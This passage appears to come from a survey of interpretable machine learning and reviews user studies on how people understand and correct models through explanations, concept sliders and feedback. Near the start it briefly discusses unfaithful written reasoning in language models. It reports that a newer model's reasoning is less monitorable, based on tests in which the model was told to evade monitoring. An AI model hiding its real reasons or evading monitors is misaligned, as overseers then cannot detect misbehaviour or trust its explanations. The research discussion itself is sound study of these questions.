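Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This is the most convenient explanation in the comparison, because a clerk can read it without any tools and reply in the same language. But the reasoning is also generated text, and Guide Labs objects that it may give a plausible reason unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

Testing the written reasoning requires changing something and observing the result. The bank could submit the same statements twice with different addresses. If the decision changes and neither piece of reasoning mentions the address, the reasoning has left out a cause. The bank could also edit a written step, by replacing "three years in the job" with "no job", for instance, and let the model continue from there. If such edits rarely change the decision, the written steps probably don't determine it.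 Reasoning that passes these tests could still leave out causes that nobody tested.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT‑6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT‑5.6 Sol's, meaning that a monitor is less able to detect misbehaviour from it. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring.

Unfaithful reasoning can mislead a clerk even when the clerk's correction works. Suppose a model wrongly refuses a loan because of the applicant's address, but its written explanation cites her debts. The clerk replies that the debts are manageable, and the model approves the loan. The clerk may then conclude that the debts caused the refusal, but the reply was new input and could have changed the decision whether or not they had.

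### Finding out what a correction changed

The bank can test a plain-language correction by experiment. Suppose it prepares two versions of each of 100 applications, changing only the address, and the model decides differently on 30 of the pairs. When the clerk's instruction is placed before each application, the model decides differently on 12. The instruction has reduced the model's reliance on the address but not ended it. The bank should also count how many other decisions changed, in case the instruction simply made the model more lenient.

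A concept layer makes some side effects visible before anyone runs such an experiment. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing from the token scores, words such as "Publisher" became less likely, as intended, but unrelated tokens such as "problem" became more likely. These tokens had a negative match with the concept, so subtracting it raised their scores. Guide Labs could see this in the model's numbers and now subtracts the concept only where the match is positive. With an instruction such as "don't mention publishing", there is no comparable list of affected words.

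Knowing which number in a model was changed doesn't reveal every effect of the change. Sun and colleagues removed the concept "overpriced" from their classifier of Yelp reviews so that it would judge businesses more by quality than by price. Crowd workers had given the classifier 4.33 out of 5 for how well its concept names fit the texts that activated them most strongly. The edit changed the classification of 2,726 reviews from negative to positive. According to a separate language model, 2,162 of these reviews did complain about prices, but the evidence of such a complaint was weak or absent in the other 564. Someone who wanted the classifier to ignore only complaints about high prices would have to read those 564 reviews to find out what else it now ignored.

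## User studies of understanding and decision-making

Real users, unlike simulated ones, have to understand an explanation before correcting a model. Most studies of this understanding show people a model and its explanations without letting them change anything. They measure how well people predict what the model will do (simulation), notice when it is wrong (error detection), and make decisions with its help.

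A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Suppose a bank's model decides 100 applications and gets 80 right. One clerk knows the scorecard by heart and predicts every decision, which is perfect simulation, but she always follows the model, so she catches none of the 20 errors and ends up with 80 right decisions. Another clerk can't predict the model at all, but he reads each file carefully and overrules 20 decisions, of which 12 were wrong and 8 were right. He ends up with 80 + 12 − 8 = 84 right decisions. He comes closer to appropriate reliance, which means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

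### Apartment prices with the weights shown or hidden

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom. Others saw only the inputs and the predicted price, so the "black box" in these experiments was a linear model with its weights hidden. In the first three experiments the model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the rounded predictions were identical for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from the display.

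In the first experiment, 1,250 people worked through ten ordinary apartments. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own price estimate. Those who saw the two-input model's weights guessed its predictions best. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people using the hidden eight-input model. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because it was more accurate on average than the participants.

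The last two apartments tested whether participants could detect the model's errors. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, although they are worth far less in such a small apartment. Participants who saw the model's weights corrected this inflated price less than those who didn't. The other apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had a known sale price. Again, participants who saw the weights made larger errors, and those who worked without a model did better than those who had one.

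Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The weights may take up so much attention that people overlook the odd layout. People may also anchor on their own guess of what the model will predict. Those who knew the weights could work out the inflated price, which then raised their own estimate. Those who didn't know them assumed the model would allow for the layout, so they guessed a lower number. If the anchoring explanation is right, people's ability to simulate the model contributed to their failure to detect its errors.

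A second experiment, with prices scaled down to a tenth, gave the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model and revised their estimates afterwards. The measure was

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

so a person who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 scores 0.5. People gave the clear two-input model about as much weight as the hidden eight-input one, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting errors. The fourth experiment left out the guessing step, which removed the anchor, but the weights still did harm. The difference was no longer significant when a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. This supports the attention account. However, the researchers had placed the warning on exactly the apartments where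 the model failed, whereas a bank would need software to recognise unusual applicants.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the visible weights to design the unusual apartments, after noticing how much the model added to the price for a bathroom. A person who has time to inspect a model can therefore find a fault that someone hurrying through cases misses on the same display. The number of weights shown also mattered, since in the first two experiments people who saw all eight were the worst at predicting the model's output and made the least accurate price estimates.

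### Comparing models of different classes

The apartment experiments used only linear models, so they can't show whether people understand white-box models better than black-box ones. Bell and colleagues directly compared the two on two public-policy problems in a paper at the 2022 FAccT conference. They tested whether people could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important input, and asked people how well they understood the model. They found that a black-box model could be as easy to understand as an interpretable one. One reason they suggest is that extra information about a model can confuse people, which fits the poor results with eight visible weights.

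*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared an ordinary image network, explained with GradCAM heat maps, with three networks meant to be readable. BagNet scores small image patches separately and adds up the scores, so its heat map shows what goes into the sum. ProtoPNet matches image patches with stored prototypes, like the part-prototype networks described earlier, and ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree. Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 people in each.

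One task showed a single prediction with its explanation and asked whether the prediction was right. Another showed explanations for four possible classes and asked which class was correct. Kim and colleagues hid the class names in both, so people had to rely on the explanations. The table gives the results for bird photographs. The last column covers photographs that the model classified correctly, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

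| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct class picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM on an ordinary network | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. A useful explanation would make them accept right predictions much more often than wrong ones, but the difference was 20 percentage points for ProtoPNet, 18 for BagNet, 5 for GradCAM and 3 for ProtoTree. In the task with four classes, GradCAM's heat maps of the ordinary network did best, so neither the readable designs nor the black box did best on both tasks. GradCAM's lead over BagNet in the four-class task was about half as large on photographs of everyday objects.

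Heat maps can help people predict a network's output (simulation) while barely helping them detect its errors. On photographs that the network had misclassified, people shown GradCAM heat maps identified the class the network had chosen 53.6% of the time, but they identified the correct class only 26.4% of the time, which is close to guessing.

The scores that ProtoTree, a prototype model, gave for how well two patches matched had almost no correlation (0.06) with people's ratings of the same pairs. Participants could follow the logic of a tree, answering 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, but they didn't see the resemblance that the model relied on. People can have the same difficulty with a concept-based model, even if its head is easy to read.

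Kim and colleagues built a separate interface for each method, so part of the difference may come from the interfaces. They also simplified the prototype models considerably. ProtoTree can take ten steps to reach a decision, which overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so participants completed only the last two steps. They found no meaningful relationship between people's answers and how well a GradCAM map covered the object in the photograph. Hagos and colleagues had used a similar overlap as evidence that their corrections improved a network's explanations.

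### Finding out what a network relies on

Before correcting a shortcut, a person has to discover that the network uses it. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could do this. They recruited 240 participants, all with a university degree, and analysed the answers of 192. The network sorted pictures of two invented animals built from blocks, which differ in the position of their legs. The researchers had arranged the training pictures so that the network also relied on the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks. Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

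One group saw only a grid of pictures sorted by the network's output. A second group saw counterfactuals, which were rows in which a picture of one animal gradually changes until the network classifies it as the other. The third group saw concepts that software had found in the network's internal activations, each shown as highlighted regions in five pictures.

| Attribute | Sorted grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
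|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals were no better than the grid overall, although they made the colour bias easier to find. The grid shows only inputs and outputs, without using an explanation method, so it can be made for any model. Many people who missed the colour bias had expected a rule without exceptions. When they saw blue animals of both kinds, they concluded that colour didn't matter, even though blue made one kind more likely.

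People shown the concepts did worse than guessing, and most wrongly concluded that the background was relevant. The highlights often covered the whole animal, and sometimes the background too. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a highlight can't show which of them matters.

This is weak evidence against concept bottleneck models. The concepts in this study had no names, the network's prediction didn't depend on them alone, and each correlated only weakly with its output (0.21 to 0.34). A clerk who reads a named concept, such as "steady job: no", doesn't have to work out what a highlighted region stands for. The scoring was also somewhat strict. Changing the background reversed 2.6% of the network's predictions and changing the block shape reversed 3.9%, but Sixt and colleagues counted only shape as relevant because its effect had a consistent direction. Some people in the counterfactual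 group noticed a faint change in the background and called it relevant, which was somewhat reasonable.

### Rules and weights for the same network

The designer of a white-box model has to choose between a list of rules and a table of weights. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared the two as explanations of neural networks that classified wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility. Each explanation was a simple model, either a small decision tree or a set of weights, and agreed with the network in 90% of the test cases. The 340 participants saw rules, weights or a random mixture of the two. They had the explanation on the screen in some trials and had to remember it in others.

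In 40 trials, people predicted the network's answer. Rules helped when people could see them, with 78.7% correct on mushrooms and 74.8% on wine, but accuracy fell to 63.9% on both when they had to rely on memory. People who learned weights did about equally well whether or not they could see them. From memory, people did better with weights than with rules on wine (72.3% against 63.9%). With the explanation on screen, they did better with rules on mushrooms (78.7% against 65.6%), where the relationships in the data were less linear. Rules may therefore work well for people who can keep the explanation in view, while weights may be better for those who have to remember it.

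In another 40 trials, people tried to reverse the network's answer by changing one attribute, as a refused borrower might want to do. On the wine task, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. The success rates did not differ significantly on the mushroom task. People with rules tended to make smaller changes, probably because a rule gives an exact threshold to cross.

An exact threshold in an explanation can mislead people if the network's own threshold is different. Suppose that, according to the rules, the bank refuses anyone with debts above 15,000, but the network approves only people with debts below 13,000. An applicant who pays her debts down to 14,900 satisfies the rule, but the network still refuses her. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also simulated their participants' reasoning on a computer. Larger changes succeeded more often in the simulation, and they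 take this as a sign that the explanations and the networks had different thresholds. If the tree itself made the decisions, as in a white-box model, crossing the threshold would be enough. The study therefore compares two explanation formats, and people might do better on the second task with a white-box model.

### Explanations that point to the wrong place

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a mismatch matters to the person reading the explanation by varying its size. Their 200 participants looked at jagged curves, each containing a hidden peak or valley that determined its class. For one group, a heat map highlighted exactly the peak or valley. For the others, it was shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area overlapped with the peak or valley. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted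 the classes of 20 more, then described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

| Overlap | Correct predictions | People who described the real pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

At 70% overlap, people did little better than guessing, and reducing the overlap further made no meaningful difference. The study was too small to settle whether the drop from 100% to 85% was real. Every group had a heat map, so the results also can't show whether a poor explanation is worse than none. The AI was simulated and always followed the true pattern, which allowed exact control but left out the faults of real explainers. Still, the threshold is a reason for caution about corrections based on attributions, since real explainers can disagree widely, as they did about the repaired network in the clothing test.

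In the group with full overlap, which saw perfect heat maps, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the classes correctly, and many others stayed near chance. Of those 23, only 12 described the real pattern, while nine described a wrong one and two said they had found none. Some of these 11 may have struggled to put the pattern into words. But a clerk who predicts a model well and misunderstands its reasons would probably edit the wrong rule.

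Participants' ratings of their own understanding were somewhat related to their accuracy, but only when the heat map was fully correct. Of those shown a heat map with 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those shown a perfect one.

### Explanations that people can explore

Several researchers have responded to such results by making explanations interactive. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) showed 24 people mock-ups of heat maps, concept scores and prototypes for a bird classifier. Each type of explanation had one static version and three interactive ones. In the first interactive version, a slider hid the less important parts of the explanation. In the second, pointing at a part showed its name or location. In the third, menus let people edit the bird and see how the prediction and explanation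 changed.

Participants liked the labels that appeared on hover more than the static version or the editable birds. Half found editing overwhelming, since six menus with two options each produce 64 possible birds. In most trials they coped by changing one feature at a time and undoing each change before trying the next. Editing also cleared up some misunderstandings. The static concept scores confused sixteen people, and six worked out what the display meant by changing the bird and watching the bars. However, how well people thought they understood the model didn't differ significantly between versions, and the study didn't test whether their understanding was correct.

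For language models, the explanation is often a page of written reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 people each ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Each participant saw the solutions in one of four layouts, decided whether each solution was right and, if it wasn't, identified the faulty step.

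| Layout | Errors detected | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | about 60 |
| Steps as lines of simple code | 82.5% | about 60 |
| Diagram linking the quantities | 85.6% | 57.9 |

Here a change of format improved error detection by 12 points and saved time, but the task was favourable. The researchers drew the solutions from a collection in which nine out of ten contained a planted error, and people who expect errors probably look harder than people who use a model that is usually right. Readers can also check school arithmetic without knowing anything about the model, whereas a bank clerk who reads "this applicant is unlikely to repay" has no calculation to check.

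### Classes and formats

Only two of these eight studies compare models of different classes.

| Study | What differed between the groups | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Visible or hidden weights, two or eight inputs | Formats |
| Bell and colleagues | Interpretable or black-box model | Classes |
| Kim and colleagues | Ordinary network with heat maps, or one of three readable designs | Classes, with different interfaces |
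| Sixt and colleagues | Three ways of explaining one network | Formats |
| Bin Rawshan and colleagues | Rules, weights or both for the same network | Formats |
| Baer and colleagues | How well a heat map matched a known pattern | Correctness within one format |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | Static or interactive mock-ups | Formats |
| Zhou and colleagues | Four layouts of the same reasoning | Formats |

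The evidence for simulation is strongest for small white-box models, since people predicted the output of the two-input model with visible weights better than that of any other version. This advantage disappears as the model grows, and a black box can gain part of it if it is explained with a small set of rules or weights. Bell and colleagues' results also suggest that not every interpretable model is easier to predict than every black box.

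No class of model is consistently best at helping people detect errors. Showing people the model's weights made them worse at it unless they estimated the price first or received a warning, and in the bird studies the best method depended on the task. People detected errors better when something drew their attention to the case itself or laid out the reasoning so that they could check it. Designers can do both for any class of model.

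There is even less evidence on decisions. For ordinary apartments, people with any version of the model made better estimates than people without one, but seeing the weights didn't improve their estimates further. The studies of birds, wines and curves asked people about the model or its predictions, rather than asking them to make decisions they could also have made without it.

None of the eight studies tested a working concept bottleneck model, so they don't show where that class would rank on any of the three abilities. Furby and colleagues tested one with people, but their participants could also correct the concepts.

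## User studies in which people correct the model

User studies can measure whether letting people correct a model improves the model, helps them make better decisions with it, and increases their trust in it. A correction can achieve one of these without the others, and most studies measure only one or two.

### Reweighting words in an email sorter

EluciDebug, the email-sorting prototype, let ordinary users edit a white-box model directly. To judge how strongly a word points to a folder, its naive Bayes classifier computes

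probability of the word in the folder = (imaginary + real occurrences of the word) / (imaginary + real occurrences of all the words the model uses)

Each word normally starts with one imaginary occurrence in each folder. Suppose the model uses ten words, which together occur 30 times in the hockey folder and 30 times in the baseball folder. "Goalie" occurs three times in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder, so its probabilities are (1 + 3) / (10 + 30) = 0.10 and (1 + 0) / (10 + 30) = 0.025. Each mention of a goalie multiplies the odds of hockey by four. If a user drags the word's hockey bar upwards until the software has added ten more imaginary occurrences, the hockey probability becomes 14 / 50 = 0.28, and each mention multiplies the odds by about 11. The edit also slightly lowers the hockey probabilities of the other words, because the total has grown. A word with three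 real occurrences in the hockey folder falls from 4 / 40 = 0.10 to 4 / 50 = 0.08. Users could also add their own words and remove words the model had chosen.

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience and gave them 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible at separating hockey and baseball messages. The software started with five messages in each folder and 1,185 unsorted ones. Forty people used the full version. The other 37 used the same type of classifier without explanations and could only label messages. The table gives averages. F1 measures accuracy and is low if the model raises many false alarms or misses many cases. A perfect score is 1.

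| | Full version | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added, removed or reweighted | 61 | – |
| F1 of the classifier people worked with | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 when retrained on the labels alone, using every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

People with the full version built a better classifier with fewer actions, and each action raised F1 about twice as much as one in the labels-only group. But the labels-only software limited the classifier to ten words, which it chose afresh after each label. When Kulesza and colleagues retrained the classifiers without that limit, the labels-only group scored higher than the full group (last row). The retraining also discarded the full group's word edits, yet that group's score still rose slightly, from 0.85 to 0.87. The edits seem mainly to have made up for a limit that the designers had set to keep the model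 readable.

Labelling did better in this comparison because the labels-only group supplied almost four times as many labels. That group was never ahead after the same number of actions, even with every word in use. Editing words therefore makes most sense when examples are scarce, such as when sorting mail for a project that began last week. The tools for editing words may also have distracted people from labelling, since three of the 40 labelled nothing.

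Afterwards, participants explained how a similar classifier would sort 12 short messages, and the full group scored 52% higher. But only that group had a list of the classifier's important words during the test, as they had in the software. The score therefore partly measures how much the list helped, and it may overstate what people had learned. The study also can't separate the effects of seeing explanations and editing words, because each group had both or neither.

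### Explanations with no way to answer them

In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues varied explanations and feedback separately. They ran two online experiments with 180 people each, using the same sports emails and another naive Bayes classifier. The model was right on 76.5% of test emails in the first experiment and 94.4% in the second. Each person reviewed 20 predictions. Half of the participants saw the three most influential words highlighted in each email. One third of all participants could give no feedback, another third confirmed or corrected the model's label, and the rest named three words that the model should use and the sport they indicate.

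The table shows how many participants agreed, at least slightly, that using the weaker model would frustrate them.

| | No feedback | Labels | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Highlighted words | 73% | 62% | 48% |

With the weaker model, explanations made people more frustrated, apparently because the highlighted words showed how badly the model reasoned. Being able to give feedback made them less frustrated. Explanations also lowered trust, while feedback raised it. With the stronger model, neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected frustration, but people who had to name words without seeing an explanation trusted the model less than people who were given neither the task nor an explanation.

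Smith-Renner and colleagues applied the feedback only after the experiments had ended, so no participant saw a corrected model. Feedback on labels raised the weaker model's accuracy by an average of 7.1 percentage points, and feedback on words raised it by 9.7. The stronger model gained only 0.7 points from labels and 1.4 from words. Naming three words takes more effort than confirming a label, so these results don't show that words are the better use of a person's time.

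People's corrections were equally good whether or not they had seen explanations, and accuracy differed by less than 0.2 points. This does not fit the assumption in explanatory interactive learning that people can correct a model better when they see its reasons. In this task, however, people already knew which words belong to hockey and which to baseball. Explanations should help more when people wouldn't expect the fault, such as when a model sorts emails by their sender.

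Some people also wrongly expected the model to improve without feedback. Of those who had given no feedback on the weaker model, 53% thought it would now correctly sort an email it had previously got wrong. Some believed that such programs learn from their own mistakes. A bank clerk who believed this could leave an error uncorrected and expect it to disappear.

### Does correcting a system lower trust in it?

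Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that correcting a system reduced people's trust in it. They had expected trust to rise if the system improved after feedback, because earlier research had shown that people trust a team leader more when the leader considers their input. Their 153 participants reviewed 90 photographs in which a supposed AI had drawn boxes around human faces. One group deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, while the other only said whether each result was correct.

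The researchers simulated the AI by drawing the boxes by hand, with errors in 18 photographs. They fixed in advance whether accuracy would rise from 70% to 90% over three rounds, fall from 90% to 70% or stay at 80%. They told the first group that the system was learning from their corrections between rounds. That group still trusted the system less and rated it as less accurate than the second group did, even when the system's accuracy rose.

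Redrawing a box may make an error more memorable than noting it. The groups also differed in that only the people who made corrections had to wait 45 seconds between rounds while the system supposedly updated, and only they had been told to expect it to learn. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments and again finds lower trust after feedback in tasks with an objectively correct answer.

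Feedback may have raised trust in the weaker email model but lowered it in Honeycutt and colleagues' study because people were judging different things. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked whether people would trust the model to sort their boss's email, after telling them that their feedback would soon improve it. People may have answered with the improved model in mind. Those who had supplied words trusted the weaker model more than those who had given no feedback, but rated it as less accurate, which fits this explanation. Honeycutt and colleagues' participants had already seen the supposedly improved system still making mistakes.

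Lower trust isn't necessarily bad. If people had overestimated the system, correcting it might make their opinion of it more accurate. But a bank that lets its clerks correct a model shouldn't assume that they will like it better as a result.

### Moving a box to the right place

Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) examined the quality of people's corrections in a larger study, *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*. They asked 713 people to correct the explanations of a fictitious image classifier. Each photograph contained a blurred face, and a box marked the part of the picture that had supposedly led the classifier to detect the face. People had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face.

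The researchers were testing for order effects. If a model's errors come early, people might distrust it from then on and give worse feedback. In the first experiment, 359 people were each given 40 boxes to correct, 60% of which were already right. The errors came mostly in the first half for one group, mostly in the second half for another, and evenly throughout for the third. In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were right. After a fake software update, everyone saw the same boxes in the second session.

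The order in which people saw the model's errors made little difference. In the first experiment, the boxes that people submitted covered an average of 75% to 76% of the face in all three groups. The effect was clearest on difficult photographs where the model's box was wrong. There, people who had seen most of the errors early submitted boxes that overlapped the model's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups, so they relied on the model slightly less. In the second experiment, the first session didn't affect how much people agreed with the model in the second session. The groups' ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness didn't differ in either experiment.

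Pesenti and colleagues describe the quality of the feedback as generally satisfactory. It was much better on easy photographs, where people covered 88% of the face, than on difficult ones, where they covered 62%. The figures for right and wrong boxes are more revealing:

| Box shown in the first experiment | Share of boxes | Face covered before | Face covered after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 100% | 80% |
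| Wrong | 40% | 12.5% on average | 69% |
| All | 100% | 65% | 76% |

People greatly improved the wrong boxes, but they also moved some of the right ones off the face. Their corrections helped overall because the model was wrong so often. If the model had placed 80% of its boxes correctly, and people had treated right and wrong boxes as they did here, coverage would have fallen from 82.5% to about 78%. People might well leave more boxes alone if the model were usually right, but asking them to correct a good explanation could still make it worse.

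The task was also simpler than marking a shortcut. Every box was already the right size, so people only had to choose its position, and everyone knows what a face looks like. They did not have to work out whether a model was relying on something irrelevant. Because no model learned from the corrections, the study doesn't show whether 69% coverage is enough for training. In Friedrich and colleagues' simulations, one training method kept most of its benefit with half a mask, while another lost most of it.

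None of these experiments involved a true black box. The email classifiers were simple models that most participants saw little of, and the two face detectors didn't exist. A study by Giang Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, which Furby and colleagues summarise, comes closer to testing one. Some people could select parts of a photograph for an image model to concentrate on, while others received fixed predictions. The first group labelled 72.7% of photographs correctly and the second 73.6%. Selecting a region changes only one prediction, whereas simulated users make lasting repairs to a network with exact masks. It remains unclear how well people can make such repairs.

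### Correcting concepts in skin images and card games

The most direct evidence on concept-based models comes from *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), in which participants used working concept bottleneck models as a second opinion. They could move a slider for each concept between 0 (absent) and 1 (present), and the model's prediction updated immediately.

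In one study, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images as malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 clinical concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". It predicted 91.2% of concepts and 88.5% of diagnoses correctly on its test data, but only 70% of diagnoses on the ten study images. Everyone saw the model's concept predictions and had sliders, and one of the two groups also saw heat maps.

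In the other study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that recommends moves. The model's concepts describe the cards, such as the player's total and the dealer's first card. The researchers prepared an accurate model and a weaker one. They trained the weaker model on cards with an unusual design for aces and sevens and tested it on ordinary cards, so it sometimes misread the hand.

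| Blackjack model | Concepts right | Recommended moves right |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| Weaker | 96.4% | 81.3% |

These figures come from the paper's description of the models. Its discussion of the results misreports the left-hand column as the accuracy of the moves, which makes the weaker model look far better than it was.

Furby and colleagues divided the players into eight groups, four for each model. The next table shows how often players chose the best move according to a standard strategy guide. The researchers report separate results for players who used their sliders and players who had sliders but didn't use them.

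| What players had | Accurate model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move, concepts and sliders, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Move, concepts and sliders, not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| The same plus heat maps, sliders used | 83.4% | 86.6% |
| The same plus heat maps, sliders not used | 83.4% | 83.5% |

Showing players the concepts improved their moves by about five points on average compared with showing only the recommendation (p = 0.042). Players who used the sliders did not do significantly better than those who had no sliders (p = 0.27) or those who had them but did not use them (p = 0.195).

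A summary row in the paper gives 83.3% for people who used the sliders and 84.7% for people who didn't. The paper seems to have swapped the two figures, because all four groups of slider users scored above 83.3%. If so, slider users scored only 1.4 points higher than people who didn't use them.

This was also not a fair test of the sliders, because players chose whether to use them. Of the 52 who could, only 23 did, and they may already have been more careful players. It would be fairer to compare everyone who had sliders with everyone who saw only the concepts, because the researchers assigned those groups. With the accurate model and no heat maps, people who saw only the concepts scored 91.0%, and people who had sliders scored lower whether or not they used them. With about 13 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the sliders helped.

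The dermatologists' results were similar. They made the right diagnosis 78.6% of the time if they had used the sliders and 78.0% if they hadn't (p = 0.46). Those with heat maps were right 81.7% of the time and those without were right 75.0% of the time (p = 0.09). With only twelve participants, the study could detect only a very large effect. No dermatologist worked without the model, so the study can't show whether it helped them.

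The significant results are also fragile. Furby and colleagues report ten p-values, most of them explicitly from one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction. Five are below 0.05, all between 0.03 and 0.042. A two-tailed test, which allows for a difference in either direction, would double a one-tailed value, so none of the five would be significant. Even if none of the effects existed, ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of producing at least one value below 0.05. The finding that showing concepts helps is therefore promising but needs to be replicated.

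### Why better concepts didn't give better predictions

In most cases, people's changes made the concept values more accurate, but the model's predictions stayed about as good or became worse. The predictions improved mainly with the weaker blackjack model.

One reason is that most changes had no effect on the prediction. The dermatologists' 93 changes to concepts altered the diagnosis 14 times, and the players' 243 changes altered the recommended move 29 times. Furby and colleagues conclude that people adjusted concepts the model wasn't sensitive to, because the people and the model based their decisions on different concepts. The two-concept loan model shows how an accurate correction can leave a decision unchanged. If the model gives an applicant 0.7 for the job and 0.2 for the debt, her score is 1 + 3 × 0.7 − 3 × 0.2 = 2.5. Correcting the values to 1 and 0 raises the score to 4, but the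 bank would have approved her anyway. Simulated users that ask about the most influential concepts avoid this wasted effort, whereas Furby and colleagues' participants had to guess which concepts those were.

Many changes were attempts to explore how the model would respond rather than corrections. Furby and colleagues counted a change as an error correction if a person moved a slider once, to a point close to either end. They counted the rest as exploration, which made up 45 of the dermatologists' 93 changes and 160 of the players' 243. About a quarter of the players' changes ended close to the original value. Briefly entering a false value to see what happens lowers the measured accuracy of the concepts, although the person may learn something from it.

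The accurate blackjack model also left almost nothing to correct. It already recommended the right move 98.9% of the time, so changing its concepts was more likely to make a right recommendation wrong than to fix a wrong one. The weaker model suited correction much better because it misidentified cards that any player could read. Koh and colleagues expected correction to help most in this kind of task. People recognised the difference. Without heat maps, they made 47 error corrections with the weaker model and 11 with the accurate one.

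In the skin study, the model misdiagnosed three of the ten images, and people who used the sliders on an image changed two or three of its 22 concepts. The fault may have lain outside the concept values. If the concepts leave out something needed to identify a melanoma, even 22 correct values may not produce the right diagnosis. A partial correction can also make a prediction worse, as it did for the loan applicant with the shared bank account.

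Furby and colleagues could have distinguished between these explanations by entering the stored concept values for the same cases. If the predictions had improved, the problem would lie in which concepts people chose and what they entered. Otherwise, even a user who made perfect corrections couldn't have improved the predictions. The paper doesn't report this test, so its results can't be compared directly with the rising curves from simulated experiments.

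### Agreement isn't trust

Furby and colleagues also conclude that interventions increased trust in the blackjack models, and that this trust was sometimes misplaced. They measured trust by how often a player's move matched the model's. Moves matched 86.7% of the time when players had adjusted a concept, compared with 77.1% when they had not.

But the higher figure counts a move as agreement if it matches either the model's original recommendation or one made after the player moved a slider. A player who wants to stand can adjust the concepts until the model also recommends standing, and her move counts as agreement. Only 76.7% of these moves matched the original recommendation, no higher than for the other moves, so the increase comes from recommendations that players helped to produce.

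The dermatologists, by contrast, agreed with the model 81.8% of the time when they left the sliders alone, although it was right on only 70% of the images. When they used the sliders, they agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that the sliders helped people adjust their trust to the model's real accuracy. It is just as likely that the dermatologists used the sliders when they already doubted the diagnosis.

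People can agree with a model as often as it is right and still not rely on it appropriately. Suppose the model is right on seven images out of ten. A doctor could agree with it on seven images by accepting all three wrong diagnoses and only four of the right ones. With two possible diagnoses, she would be right on just four images.

### Concept edits that did help

Two studies that Furby and colleagues summarise had better results, perhaps because people's edits affected the output more directly. In Mysore and colleagues' (2023) document recommender, users edited the concepts that described their interests. Recommendations were 20% to 47% more accurate with the edited values than with the initial ones. Users know their own interests best, so they were unlikely to enter a wrong value by misreading the case.

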